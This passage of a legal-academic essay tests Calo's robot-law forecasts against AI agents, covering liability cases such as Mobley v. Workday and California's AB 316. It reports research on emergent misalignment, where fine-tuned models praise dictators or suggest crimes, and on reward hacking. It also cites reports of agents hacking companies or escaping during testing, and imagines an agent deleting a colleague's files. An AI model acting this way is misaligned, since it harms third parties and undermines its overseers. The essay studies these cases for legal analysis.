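Another of Matthias's points has held up better. An engineer can read a conventional program line by line and correct it, but what a neural network learns is spread over a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. As a result, even after training ends, people can find out what the network will do only by testing it. The lift's manufacturer would have this problem even if the lift stopped learning on the day it was installed.

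### Learning in use and training before release

The second point describes AI agents much better than the first. A developer trains the model before release, and ordinary use does not change its numerical settings. If the agent that orders printer toner makes a mistake, its model stays the same.

There are exceptions. Developers replace their models with new versions, sometimes under the same product name. Many agents also keep notes on past jobs, which the surrounding program later adds to the model's input. After six months of note-taking, an agent might behave quite differently, like the lift. But the notes are text that people can read and delete.

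If the model stays the same, its surprises must have other sources. Some come from training, because the developer rewards certain answers to tasks and the network generalizes from them in ways that nobody chose. Others come from the input. The model receives the user's request, web pages, emails and error messages as one long text, and a small change in wording or an instruction hidden in a web page can change its next step. The software also picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different results.

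Long tasks make all of this worse. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of doing something its user would object to, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This model is crude, since real steps are not independent and agents often correct their own mistakes. But agents can also build on a mistake, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month.

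This difference in mechanism weakens the argument for a responsibility gap. The lift's manufacturer could say that the machine had changed between its sale and the day it stranded the executive. The developer of an unchanged model can't say that, because it had the same model before release and could have run it on as many test cases as it liked. The developer can still correctly say that no one can test everything, but this has always been true of software.

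Matthias considered statistical evidence of this kind but dismissed it, writing that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. He seems to have dismissed it too quickly. Drug makers cannot predict which patients will react badly, but we don't usually conclude that nobody could be responsible when one does. A maker that knows how often and how badly its product fails has a good deal of control over whether and how to sell it.

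### Emergent abilities and emergent misalignment

People who study language models also use the word "emergent", but in other senses. An emergent ability is one that small models lack but that seems to appear suddenly in larger models of the same kind. It mainly surprises developers who try to predict what a larger model can do by extrapolating from smaller ones. An agent might still behave quite predictably while using such an ability.

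Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. As Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Emergent Mirage*, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps become smooth improvement if researchers use a continuous measure. For example, a test might ask for a sum with a ten-digit answer and give credit only when every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will pass about 11% of such tests (0.8^10). At 90% it passes 35%, and at 99% it passes 90%. Accuracy per digit rises by less than a quarter from the first case to the last, while the score rises more than eightfold.

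Emergent misalignment is closer to what worried robot law scholars. It occurs when a model learns something bad on one narrow task and then behaves badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model further training on specialized examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security flaw. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for the eradication of humanity.

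A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but was still coherent. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had registered in advance.

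As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course and fine-tuned a model on that. Most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that it depended on what the code implied about its author's intentions as well as on the flaws.

Researchers at OpenAI soon extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and every subject produced emergent misalignment. When someone asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the model saw no bad examples and only received higher scores for wrong answers.

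The same researchers compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

So the model may have picked up the bad character long before fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) partly supports this idea. It linked similar patterns in four other models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites follow-up studies in which the effect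 came from examples in the prompt, without further training, and from "reward hacking", where a model in training learns to exploit flaws in how its developer scores it.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao and colleagues reproduced it in a smaller model, using risky financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to correct the model's behavior, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they made the good and bad answers similar in length. Nadaf, working with the same model, did not find the original contrast in the graded answers. Versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, against 4.5% to 8.0% for the supposedly harmless educational versions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with almost the same overall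 rate could misbehave in very different ways. They also consider the cause unresolved.

Emergent misalignment is not emergence in Calo's sense, because it is useful to no one. When it comes from fine-tuning, it is also present before the agent starts its first job, so developers and deployers have a chance to catch it. By contrast, no one could have checked the lift in advance for what it would learn from future passengers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. Wang and colleagues sometimes saw the toxic persona become active before their ordinary tests showed anything wrong.

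### Do agents have intentions?

Calo's view of intent was easy to accept for a machine that flipped pancakes, but it is harder to accept for an agent that writes out a plan, gives reasons for each step and changes the plan when a step fails. The stated reasons are not conclusive evidence of intent, since they may leave out what led the model to its answer. But an agent's conduct can look purposeful even if one ignores those reasons.

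Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, tested this by asking an agent to build a small web server with a login system and sabotaging its working environment with missing software, file permission errors, conflicting connections and a configuration that became corrupt partway through. In fifty trials the agent never replaced its goal with an easier one, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred at once than when the problems were mild. When all four occurred, small fixes could not work, so it dropped its tools and tried something new, such as another programming language. Its strategy moved further from anything in the original request as it met more obstacles.

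Courts infer people's purposes from behaviour like this because they can't observe thoughts directly. They also attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has always been a tool for assigning responsibility, and that judges can use it for AI agents without deciding whether the agents are conscious. Gervais and Nay would assign that responsibility to the people and companies behind the agents, and do not want to make the agents legal persons.

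However, the experiment shows less than they suggest. The researchers supplied the goal, and one would also expect a good tool to stick to it. The agent supplied the means. Suppose it had deleted a colleague's files to make room for the server. The user would have intended to have a server but not to delete the files, so the deletion is the act that lacks an intention.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would deny that the agent can supply it. He distinguishes states that mean something to the system that has them from states that mean something only to an observer. Someone who believes there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because the reading never meant anything to the thermometer. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer. A model might have drawn a different token, but this doesn't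 mean it chose the one it drew. He thinks the same of models that reason step by step, since they generate the steps in the same way as everything else, and of programs that select the most common of several solutions they produce, since they count the solutions without weighing reasons.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but the rest of his argument is more doubtful. Knowing that a system calculates probabilities doesn't settle whether it acts for reasons, just as knowing that brains work by firing neurons doesn't settle whether people do. Many philosophers define mental states by their role in behaviour and would not accept that a model's states mean nothing to it merely because of how it produces text. Keshet is also asking whether a model can deserve moral blame, while the legal question is what to do about the deleted files. On that question, he agrees with Gervais and Nay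 that responsibility stays with humans and their institutions.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that present AI agents have no intentions in the human sense. They worry that a company might therefore escape liability by having a program speak for it, because many legal rules depend on a state of mind. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a particular state of mind, they would hold the people who design and use the program to a standard of reasonable care.

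They also explain why this would not be unfair. The law often asks what a human speaker really thought because fear of being sued might stop people from saying valuable things. A program has no such fear, so there is no reason to give it the same protection.

This is a change from 2015, although Ayres and Balkin still agree with Calo about what the machines are like. Calo saw little to gain by pretending that they have intent, but here the pretence stops people from escaping a legal duty by handing the job to software. The proposal also partly answers his complaint about Chopra and White, because it gives courts a reason to use the pretence in some cases and not others. But the presumption covers only foreseeable consequences, and emergence troubled Calo because some consequences would not be foreseeable.

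## Who is liable when an agent does something nobody intended?

Courts usually decide fault by asking what a person intended, what they could have foreseen and what they controlled. Calo thought these questions might have no useful answer when a machine is unpredictable by design. Balkin added that it would be hard to know whose conduct to examine, because so many people would have helped build the machine. These forecasts can be compared with the statutes, lawsuits and investigations that existed by December 2026.

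### Intent, foreseeability and control

In Calo's basic case, someone buys a robot and sends it to clean a room or deliver a package. The robot does the job in a way nobody expected and badly injures a bystander. Calo also considered a bot that the artist Darius Kazemi had written to buy random items on Amazon, and imagined it buying Nazi memorabilia in France, in apparent breach of French law. A criminal court would look for mens rea, the state of mind that most crimes require, by asking whether Kazemi intended the purchase, knew about it, or at least had reason to know that his bot would break the law. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether he should have foreseen the risk. If the answer to all these questions is no, there may be a victim but, as Calo put it, "no perpetrator to whom the law can attribute this harm".

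His third concern was an old rule about proof. In 1863 an English court decided the case of a man hit by a barrel that had fallen from a warehouse window. The man could not show what had gone wrong inside, but barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the owner had to explain. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It helps a victim only if the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. Calo asked how the rule would apply to an injury caused by several robotic systems that together diagnose and treat a hospital patient. The manufacturer might control one part and various programmers the others, and perhaps nobody would control the whole.

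Calo suggested two ways the law might respond. The first was to make it a minor offence to deploy a machine physically capable of a particular harm if that harm then happens. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent. A conviction would recognize the victim's injury, and the threat of one would discourage people from using dangerous technology without a good reason. This would be a real change, because American criminal law mostly reserves liability without mens rea for especially sensitive matters, such as sex with a minor, and for trivial ones, such as traffic infractions.

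The second was a shift in tort law from foreseeability to risk management. Environmental and financial regulators already work this way. They try to keep overall risk tolerable and do not need to establish who should have foreseen a particular accident.

### Many hands

Balkin listed the people a victim might sue: the owner, the operator, the retailer, the designers of the hardware and the operating system, and any number of programmers. Existing law can deal with someone who programs a robot to hurt people, but he expected such cases to be rare. Anyone who introduces a new technology can foresee that it will eventually injure someone, but each person on the list may not be able to foresee how and when.

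Balkin also thought it would be hard to prove who caused an injury. Software has layers, and different people write and update each one. A fault may appear only when several layers interact, so everyone involved can show that their own part worked. Liability without fault would avoid some of these problems, but he warned that it might stifle innovation and might not be appropriate in criminal law.

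AI agents also have these layers. The developer's model runs inside the deployer's program, which relies on other firms' websites. But Balkin's account of diffuse authorship is only partly right for agents, because most of an agent's choices come from the model, which is usually made by a single large company that is easy to find and can afford to pay damages.

Balkin also predicted that people would be opportunistic about emergence, claiming the credit and the legal rights when their machine wrote a good song, but pleading that nobody could have predicted its behaviour when it defamed someone. He wanted the law to anticipate this when allocating benefits and responsibilities.

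### A shopping agent buys fireworks

A real case soon came close to Calo's hypothetical. In 2014 the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a bot $100 in bitcoin a week to spend at random on a darknet market, and had the purchases sent to a gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland. One purchase was a packet of ecstasy pills. The local prosecutor seized the exhibition in January 2015, returned everything except the drugs a few months later, and charged nobody.

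The pills were not very surprising, since a program that buys at random from a market full of drugs will eventually buy some. Kazemi's bot is a weak example for the same reason. Its owner could not predict the next purchase, but he knew it could be almost anything on Amazon. A present-day shopping agent is a harder case because it has a purpose and may do something illegal to achieve an innocent goal.

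Suppose a woman in California asks a shopping agent to find "something spectacular" for her father's birthday, for under $150. The agent finds a website that sells aerial fireworks, pays with her stored card and arranges delivery. California bans private individuals from possessing such fireworks without a permit. The woman is out when the parcel arrives, so it goes to a neighbour, who burns her hands when it ignites in her hallway.

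The shop is the obvious defendant, because it knew what it sold and where it sent it. If the shop has disappeared, the neighbour will turn to the agent's developer, deployer and user.

The developer trained the model but did not control the list of shops or the payment tool. It may never have heard of the shop, and it did not intend the model to buy fireworks. In a negligence case, much would depend on what the developer did before release. If it tested how the model handles vague requests, found that the model sometimes buys restricted goods, and warned deployers, a court might well decide that it had been careful enough. If it found this out and did not warn them, the neighbour's claim would be much stronger.

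The deployer had no criminal intent either, but it is the most promising target for a negligence claim because it could have checked orders before paying for them. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a rough formula for negligence, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose the agent makes a million purchases a year and one in 100,000 injures somebody, at an average cost of $20,000. That is ten injuries and $200,000 of harm a year. If checking every order against a list of restricted goods would cost $50,000 a year and prevent half the injuries, it would prevent $100,000 of harm, so a deployer that skipped the check was negligent by Hand's formula.

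The user wanted a present and did not know she was buying fireworks, so she probably has no mens rea unless she finds out what is in the parcel and keeps it. She may have been careless if the agent showed her the order and she approved it without looking. But if the deployer had advertised an agent that shops without supervision, it's hard to see what a reasonable person would have done differently. She chose the request, but she could have cancelled the order only if she knew about it.

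As Calo predicted, none of the three had exclusive control. But courts had relaxed that requirement long before he wrote. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which he cites, a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's supreme court called on the doctors and nurses to explain their conduct, even though the patient could not say which of them had hurt him. Agents can also leave better evidence than barrels, because the surrounding program can record every step.

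The old rule also requires that the accident be one that doesn't normally happen unless someone was careless, and this condition causes more trouble. A barrel in the street meets it, but a bad purchase by an agent may not, because agents make some mistakes even when everyone has taken reasonable care.

Calo's forecast about mens rea fits this case, since a crime may have taken place even though none of the three had a guilty mind. The minor offence he proposed would need rewriting, though. His wording requires the machine to be "physically capable" of the harm, which would arguably exclude a program that only places orders. Without those words, the user might be the easiest person to convict, despite having had the least power to prevent the accident. The "failure to prevent" offence that the Australian review suggested avoids this problem by applying to companies.

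### California bars one excuse

Balkin's opportunist would tell the neighbour that the agent did it by itself. That has not been a defence in California since 1 January 2026. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which lawyers know by its bill number, AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers all three defendants in the fireworks case.

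AB 316 was mostly preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found one defendant who had tried this defence and none who had succeeded with it. The defendant was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

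Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's share of the fault. The final law expressly allows defendants to present such evidence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that the bill would not make it easier for victims to prove their case. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

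AB 316 is narrow. It bars the deployer in the fireworks case from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the deployer can still argue that no one could have foreseen what the agent would do. In practice, these can be nearly the same argument. The law therefore rules out blaming the software but does not solve the foreseeability problem Calo raised.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

An important American case about responsibility for automated decisions concerns hiring software made by Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

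In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software vendor could be such an agent if employers had delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The legal agent in this case is Workday itself rather than its screening tools, which are not AI agents.

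Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it do not know. Because the employers lack intent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the statutes covered the vendor. Lin wrote that agency liability exists to close this gap, and that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating a job to software and delegating it to a person. If they did, a company that calculated lower pensions for women by hand would be liable, but one that sold a program to do the same calculation would not.

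The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss* (2024). It let him proceed with his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The claims that depended on a state of mind failed, much as Calo would have expected. The court did not need a new doctrine to let the others continue, because Congress had long ago made some discrimination unlawful without intent, an alternative that most criminal laws do not offer.

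This route has difficulties. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, although private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue. The law also normally requires an agent to be under the control of the person it acts for, but an employer cannot see how Workday's software reaches its recommendations. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override individual decisions or cancel the contract.

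That answer alone is too broad, since nearly every business can cancel its software subscriptions. Chang therefore adds a second test based on how much weight the software has in the decision. A vendor that scores applicants takes part in hiring, while one that only stores their details provides a tool. This distinction is sensible, and it would put most AI agents in the same category as Workday. But the reasoning depends on statutes that name agents as possible defendants, so it would not make the deployer of the shopping agent liable for the neighbour's burns.

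The court is still far from deciding whether the tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a nationwide age claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026 the court rejected most of the company's objections to amended claims, as Fellows (2026) reports in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for more nationwide classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

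Workday's arguments are almost an illustration of Balkin's. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer chooses which features to turn on and how to configure them, and that recruiters make the final decisions. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Yet according to Mobley's complaint, Workday's website promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". These statements may be compatible if the software usually recommends and a person usually decides, but a company has reason to emphasize the software's role when selling it and the person's role when defending a lawsuit.

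Workday has a reasonable point about causation. It says that plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, they will have difficulty showing that the software kept any particular person from getting a job. The problem of many hands may be a bigger obstacle at this later stage than it was when the court only had to decide whether Workday could be sued.

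### A withdrawn directive and an expected investigation

In September 2022 the European Commission tried to address the problem of proof by proposing an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a defendant was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the system's harmful output. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims suing for negligence therefore have to rely on national law, although the EU's new product liability rules offer some help with claims about defective software.

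European regulators have been more active. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. On 4 December 2026 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four companies were hacked, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commission could fine OpenAI and Anthropic up to 3% of their yearly sales each under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so does not cover agents that escaped during testing.

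This is quite close to the risk management Calo had in mind. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended or foresaw a particular break-in, only that the company failed to meet its obligations under the Act. But the fines would not go to the hacked companies. Calo expected tort law itself to give more weight to risk and less to foreseeability, but so far Europe has added a regulator and left the victims' negligence claims much as they were.

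### Proposals for dividing the losses

Some scholars would make developers strictly liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Developers know the most about their models, and having to pay for every accident would give them a reason to look for safety measures that courts do not yet require.

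Balkin had already raised the main objection, that this could stifle innovation. The objection is more serious when the potential harm is larger. In the fireworks example, a deployer that installed the $50,000 check would still cause about five injuries a year, with costs totaling $100,000. The victims would bear that cost under negligence, while under strict liability the deployer would pay it and could recover it by adding ten cents to each of its million purchases. Ten cents is very unlikely to stop anyone from building a shopping agent. But the same rule could bankrupt a company whose agent disrupted a hospital network, and that risk might deter a small developer. Strict liability also doesn't fully solve Calo's problem because, as he pointed out, courts may still require the harm to be foreseeable.

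Under a negligence rule, a firm is liable only if it failed to do what a reasonable firm would have done, so careful firms are not bankrupted. A natural version for agents would focus on the deployer, which chooses the agent's tools, its spending limits and the steps a person must approve. Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care is a rule of this kind. The approach is attractive because the court would examine human decisions, as it always has, and nobody would have to work out what the agent "meant".

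But the victim has to prove what those decisions were. The neighbour with burnt hands doesn't know whether the deployer considered a list of restricted goods, what it would have cost, or how often similar purchases had gone wrong. An American plaintiff can demand documents about this once a lawsuit is under way, but needs money and expert help to use them. Courts also have few settled customs to compare the deployer's conduct with. The withdrawn European directive would have eased the problem of proof, and the lack of customs should become less of a problem as regulators and insurers write standards.

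A third approach borrows from the law of agency. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human agents such as lawyers and brokers. In both cases, someone delegates a task to an agent who knows more about how it is being done, has discretion over the details, and might not be loyal. The law imposes duties on human agents, including loyalty and care. A duty of loyalty would forbid the shopping agent's deployer from steering customers towards shops that pay it a commission, at least without telling them. Kolt argues that new technical and legal infrastructure is needed to make agents visible to outsiders and to allocate liability for what they do.

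The comparison with human agents is useful for describing what can go wrong, but less useful for making anyone pay damages. A human broker wants to earn a fee and avoid a lawsuit, while a program has neither motive. Kolt himself doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as usual on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people cannot interpret. The duties would have to fall on the companies behind the agent, and they would mainly protect the user, because an agent owes loyalty to the person it acts for and not to other people. For injuries to strangers, agency law has to be combined with one of the other approaches.

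Of the three, negligence with better access to evidence seems the best default for ordinary harms. Strict liability is most attractive where a stranger suffers serious injury and the company can insure against that risk.

### Is agent misconduct now foreseeable?

Known cases of agents misbehaving are a strong objection to Calo's forecast about foreseeability. OpenAI has itself published cases involving its own agents, and agents have broken into a government portal and several companies. It would be strange for a developer to tell a court in 2027 that nobody could have imagined an agent entering a system without permission.

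Negligence law supports the objection, because it requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover compensation because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. American courts take a broadly similar approach. An agent that finds a new way past a portal's controls presents a similar case, because the intrusion is foreseeable even if the method is a surprise.

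Writers on robots had long compared them to dogs, and Calo asked whether an owner might be responsible the second time a robot hurts someone, as with a dog that has bitten before. An owner learns about only one dog from its first bite, but every copy of a model has the same numerical settings, so when one copy breaks into a database, the developer learns something about all of them. By this analogy, the developer might be responsible the next time any copy does the same.

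Calo's forecast looks wrong for the kinds of misconduct that firms have already documented, at least as far as developers and large deployers are concerned. He was writing about machines that would "legitimately surprise all involved", but a machine can surprise everyone in the details of what it does while behaving broadly as expected. Balkin saw part of this when he wrote that some injury at some point is always foreseeable. Since 2015, companies have become able to name the kinds of injury and often to estimate how frequent they are.

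One limit of the objection is that it depends on how broadly one describes the harm. It is foreseeable that any agent might do something bad, but knowing that doesn't help anyone decide what to do about it. A narrower description, such as "the agent might buy restricted goods," is more useful because it suggests a precaution. Lawyers will argue over the description, and plaintiffs will prefer a broad one.

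Foreseeability also depends on how many tasks a person is responsible for. If the shopping agent causes one injury per 100,000 purchases, a deployer handling a million purchases a year should expect ten injuries, and the chance of a year without any is less than 1 in 20,000. A user who makes 100 purchases a year has only a 0.1% chance of causing an injury. This difference is a good reason to put most of the liability on companies. It also means that a user may honestly claim not to have foreseen an injury.

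Even if the harm was foreseeable, the neighbour still has to show that somebody failed to take a reasonable precaution. If the deployer had installed its check and the fireworks got through anyway, she might lose even though everyone had expected a few such accidents.

Statistical predictability is much less useful for proving mens rea. A deployer can be almost sure that its agent will make some illegal purchases this year, but criminal courts generally require knowledge of something more specific. A construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die, yet nobody prosecutes it for knowingly killing him. A prosecutor could more plausibly allege recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, if the deployer had seen its agent buy fireworks thirty times and done nothing. Even then, nobody would be criminally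 liable for the first few purchases.

Calo's forecast is also more persuasive for agents that interact, where he thought surprises would be most common. A developer can test its own model extensively without learning how it will bargain with three other firms' agents, each responding to the others. No company has seen that combination before, and it may be that none of them has the complete record afterwards.

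Relying on documented misconduct could also discourage companies from publishing their agents' failures, since doing so gives future plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about the danger. Courts can reduce the temptation to publish less because negligence covers what a defendant should have known as well as what it did know. A developer that never tested whether its agents break into other people's systems could hardly defend itself by saying it didn't know they might.

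## Do people respond to a text-based agent as they did to robots?

Social valence, the third quality on Calo's list, is about how people feel towards a machine and what those feelings lead them to do. Calo thought robots affected people this way "to a greater degree than perhaps any technology in history". He was mostly thinking of machines that people could watch move, but an AI agent usually appears to its user as text on a screen.

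### What Calo expected

Calo argued that the law tends to divide the world into persons and tools. If a man jumps out of a warehouse window, a court asks whether he was acting within the scope of his job, a question it wouldn't ask about a falling barrel. If a driver tries to run down one person and hits another, the law treats him as if he had intended to hit the second. But if he was aiming at a fire hydrant when he hit someone, the law regards the injury as a tragic mistake. Calo thought there was a case for treating a humanoid robot more like the intended victim than like the hydrant when someone tries to smash it and injures a bystander.

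Calo also expected people to become attached to machines and take risks for them. American courts compensate someone who gets hurt rescuing a stranger, but not a possession or a pet, and Calo asked whether that was fair to people whose attachment to a machine was deep and predictable. If somebody destroyed such a machine, its market price might not cover the loss. A robot in the home could make people feel observed even before it collected any data, and could exploit their social reactions to get information from them.

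Companies would have reasons to manage how people respond to robots. A hospital might introduce patients to a surgical robot if that made lawsuits less likely, something it wouldn't consider doing with a scalpel. The manufacturer might insist that nobody give the robot a name or a gender, hoping that an injured patient would sue someone else.

### Triangles, a closet and a battlefield

Calo believed it takes very little to set off a social response. His classic evidence is *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), in which Heider and Simmel showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. In the film, two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap for a door. The women watched it twice and wrote down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, two men fight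 over a girl, who hides in a room until one of them helps her escape. The remaining viewer used almost entirely geometrical terms, but she was calling the large triangle "he" by the end.

The shapes had no faces or voices, so movement was enough for people to describe them as if they had personalities. But people can call a triangle a bully without acting on it, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone would treat a triangle differently as a result.

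In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that chatted with them, showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. An adult then interrupted the game and ordered the robot into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but the adult put it in anyway. In interviews afterward, 54% of the children said this was not all right, compared with 98% for a person in a similar situation and none for a broom.

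The children's other answers were just as mixed. Sixty per cent thought Robovie had feelings and 77% thought it could be their friend, but only 14% objected to a person owning it and 11% to a person selling it. When asked whether it was alive, 38% would not say yes or no. Kahn's group suggested that such robots might belong to a new category of being, and Calo drew on this when he predicted a legal category "halfway between person and object".

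Two features of the experiment matter for AI agents. First, hidden operators controlled Robovie, because no robot of the time could have kept up its side of the conversation. When the interviewer suggested that Robovie was being controlled, 81% of the children disagreed. Second, Robovie talked. Kahn and colleagues did not put a silent robot in the closet for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the children's sympathy came from its body and how much from its pleading. Age also made a difference, as 70% of the 12-year-olds objected to the closet but only 37% of the 15-year-olds did.

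Calo quotes P. W. Singer's account of a bomb-disposal soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a disabled robot. He also cites *The Quiet Professional* (2013), for which Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they used every day. According to PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013), the specialists often gave their robots names and genders and showed a kind of empathy towards them.

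The dissertation itself is more restrained. Carpenter found that soldiers overwhelmingly saw the robot as a mechanical tool, and she found little evidence that they felt towards it as they would towards a friend or colleague. Some described it as a mascot, and others as an extension of themselves, which makes sense because they steer it by remote control. One sergeant told her that robots were useful because they were expendable. Another said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, "it would be anger and frustration", usually because it had lost its radio connection. The interviews support Calo's claim that people don't treat robots quite like other equipment, but also suggest that the soldier under fire was unusual.

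### The polite computer users

Part of Calo's evidence came from research on ordinary desktop computers, not robots. In the 1990s Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, a theory known as "computers are social actors". In their best-known experiment, which tested politeness, a computer taught each student some facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 among the ten students who used the same computer and 4.5 among the ten who used the other one, as if the first group were being polite to the machine. The program used no voice or pictures and never called itself "I".

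Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure as closely as possible with 132 people. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups. Participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two were connected, but the simpler explanation is that the effect had disappeared. Heyselaar suspects the effect depends on novelty. Students in the early 1990s had mostly used computers for email and word processing, and had rarely used one that seemed to respond socially.

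The first experiment had only ten people per group, so it might also have exaggerated the effect. A follow-up, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, gives some reason to think the effect was real. Adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed it, but those aged 43 to 51 did. The older group are roughly the people who were at school or university when Reeves and Nass were doing their research.

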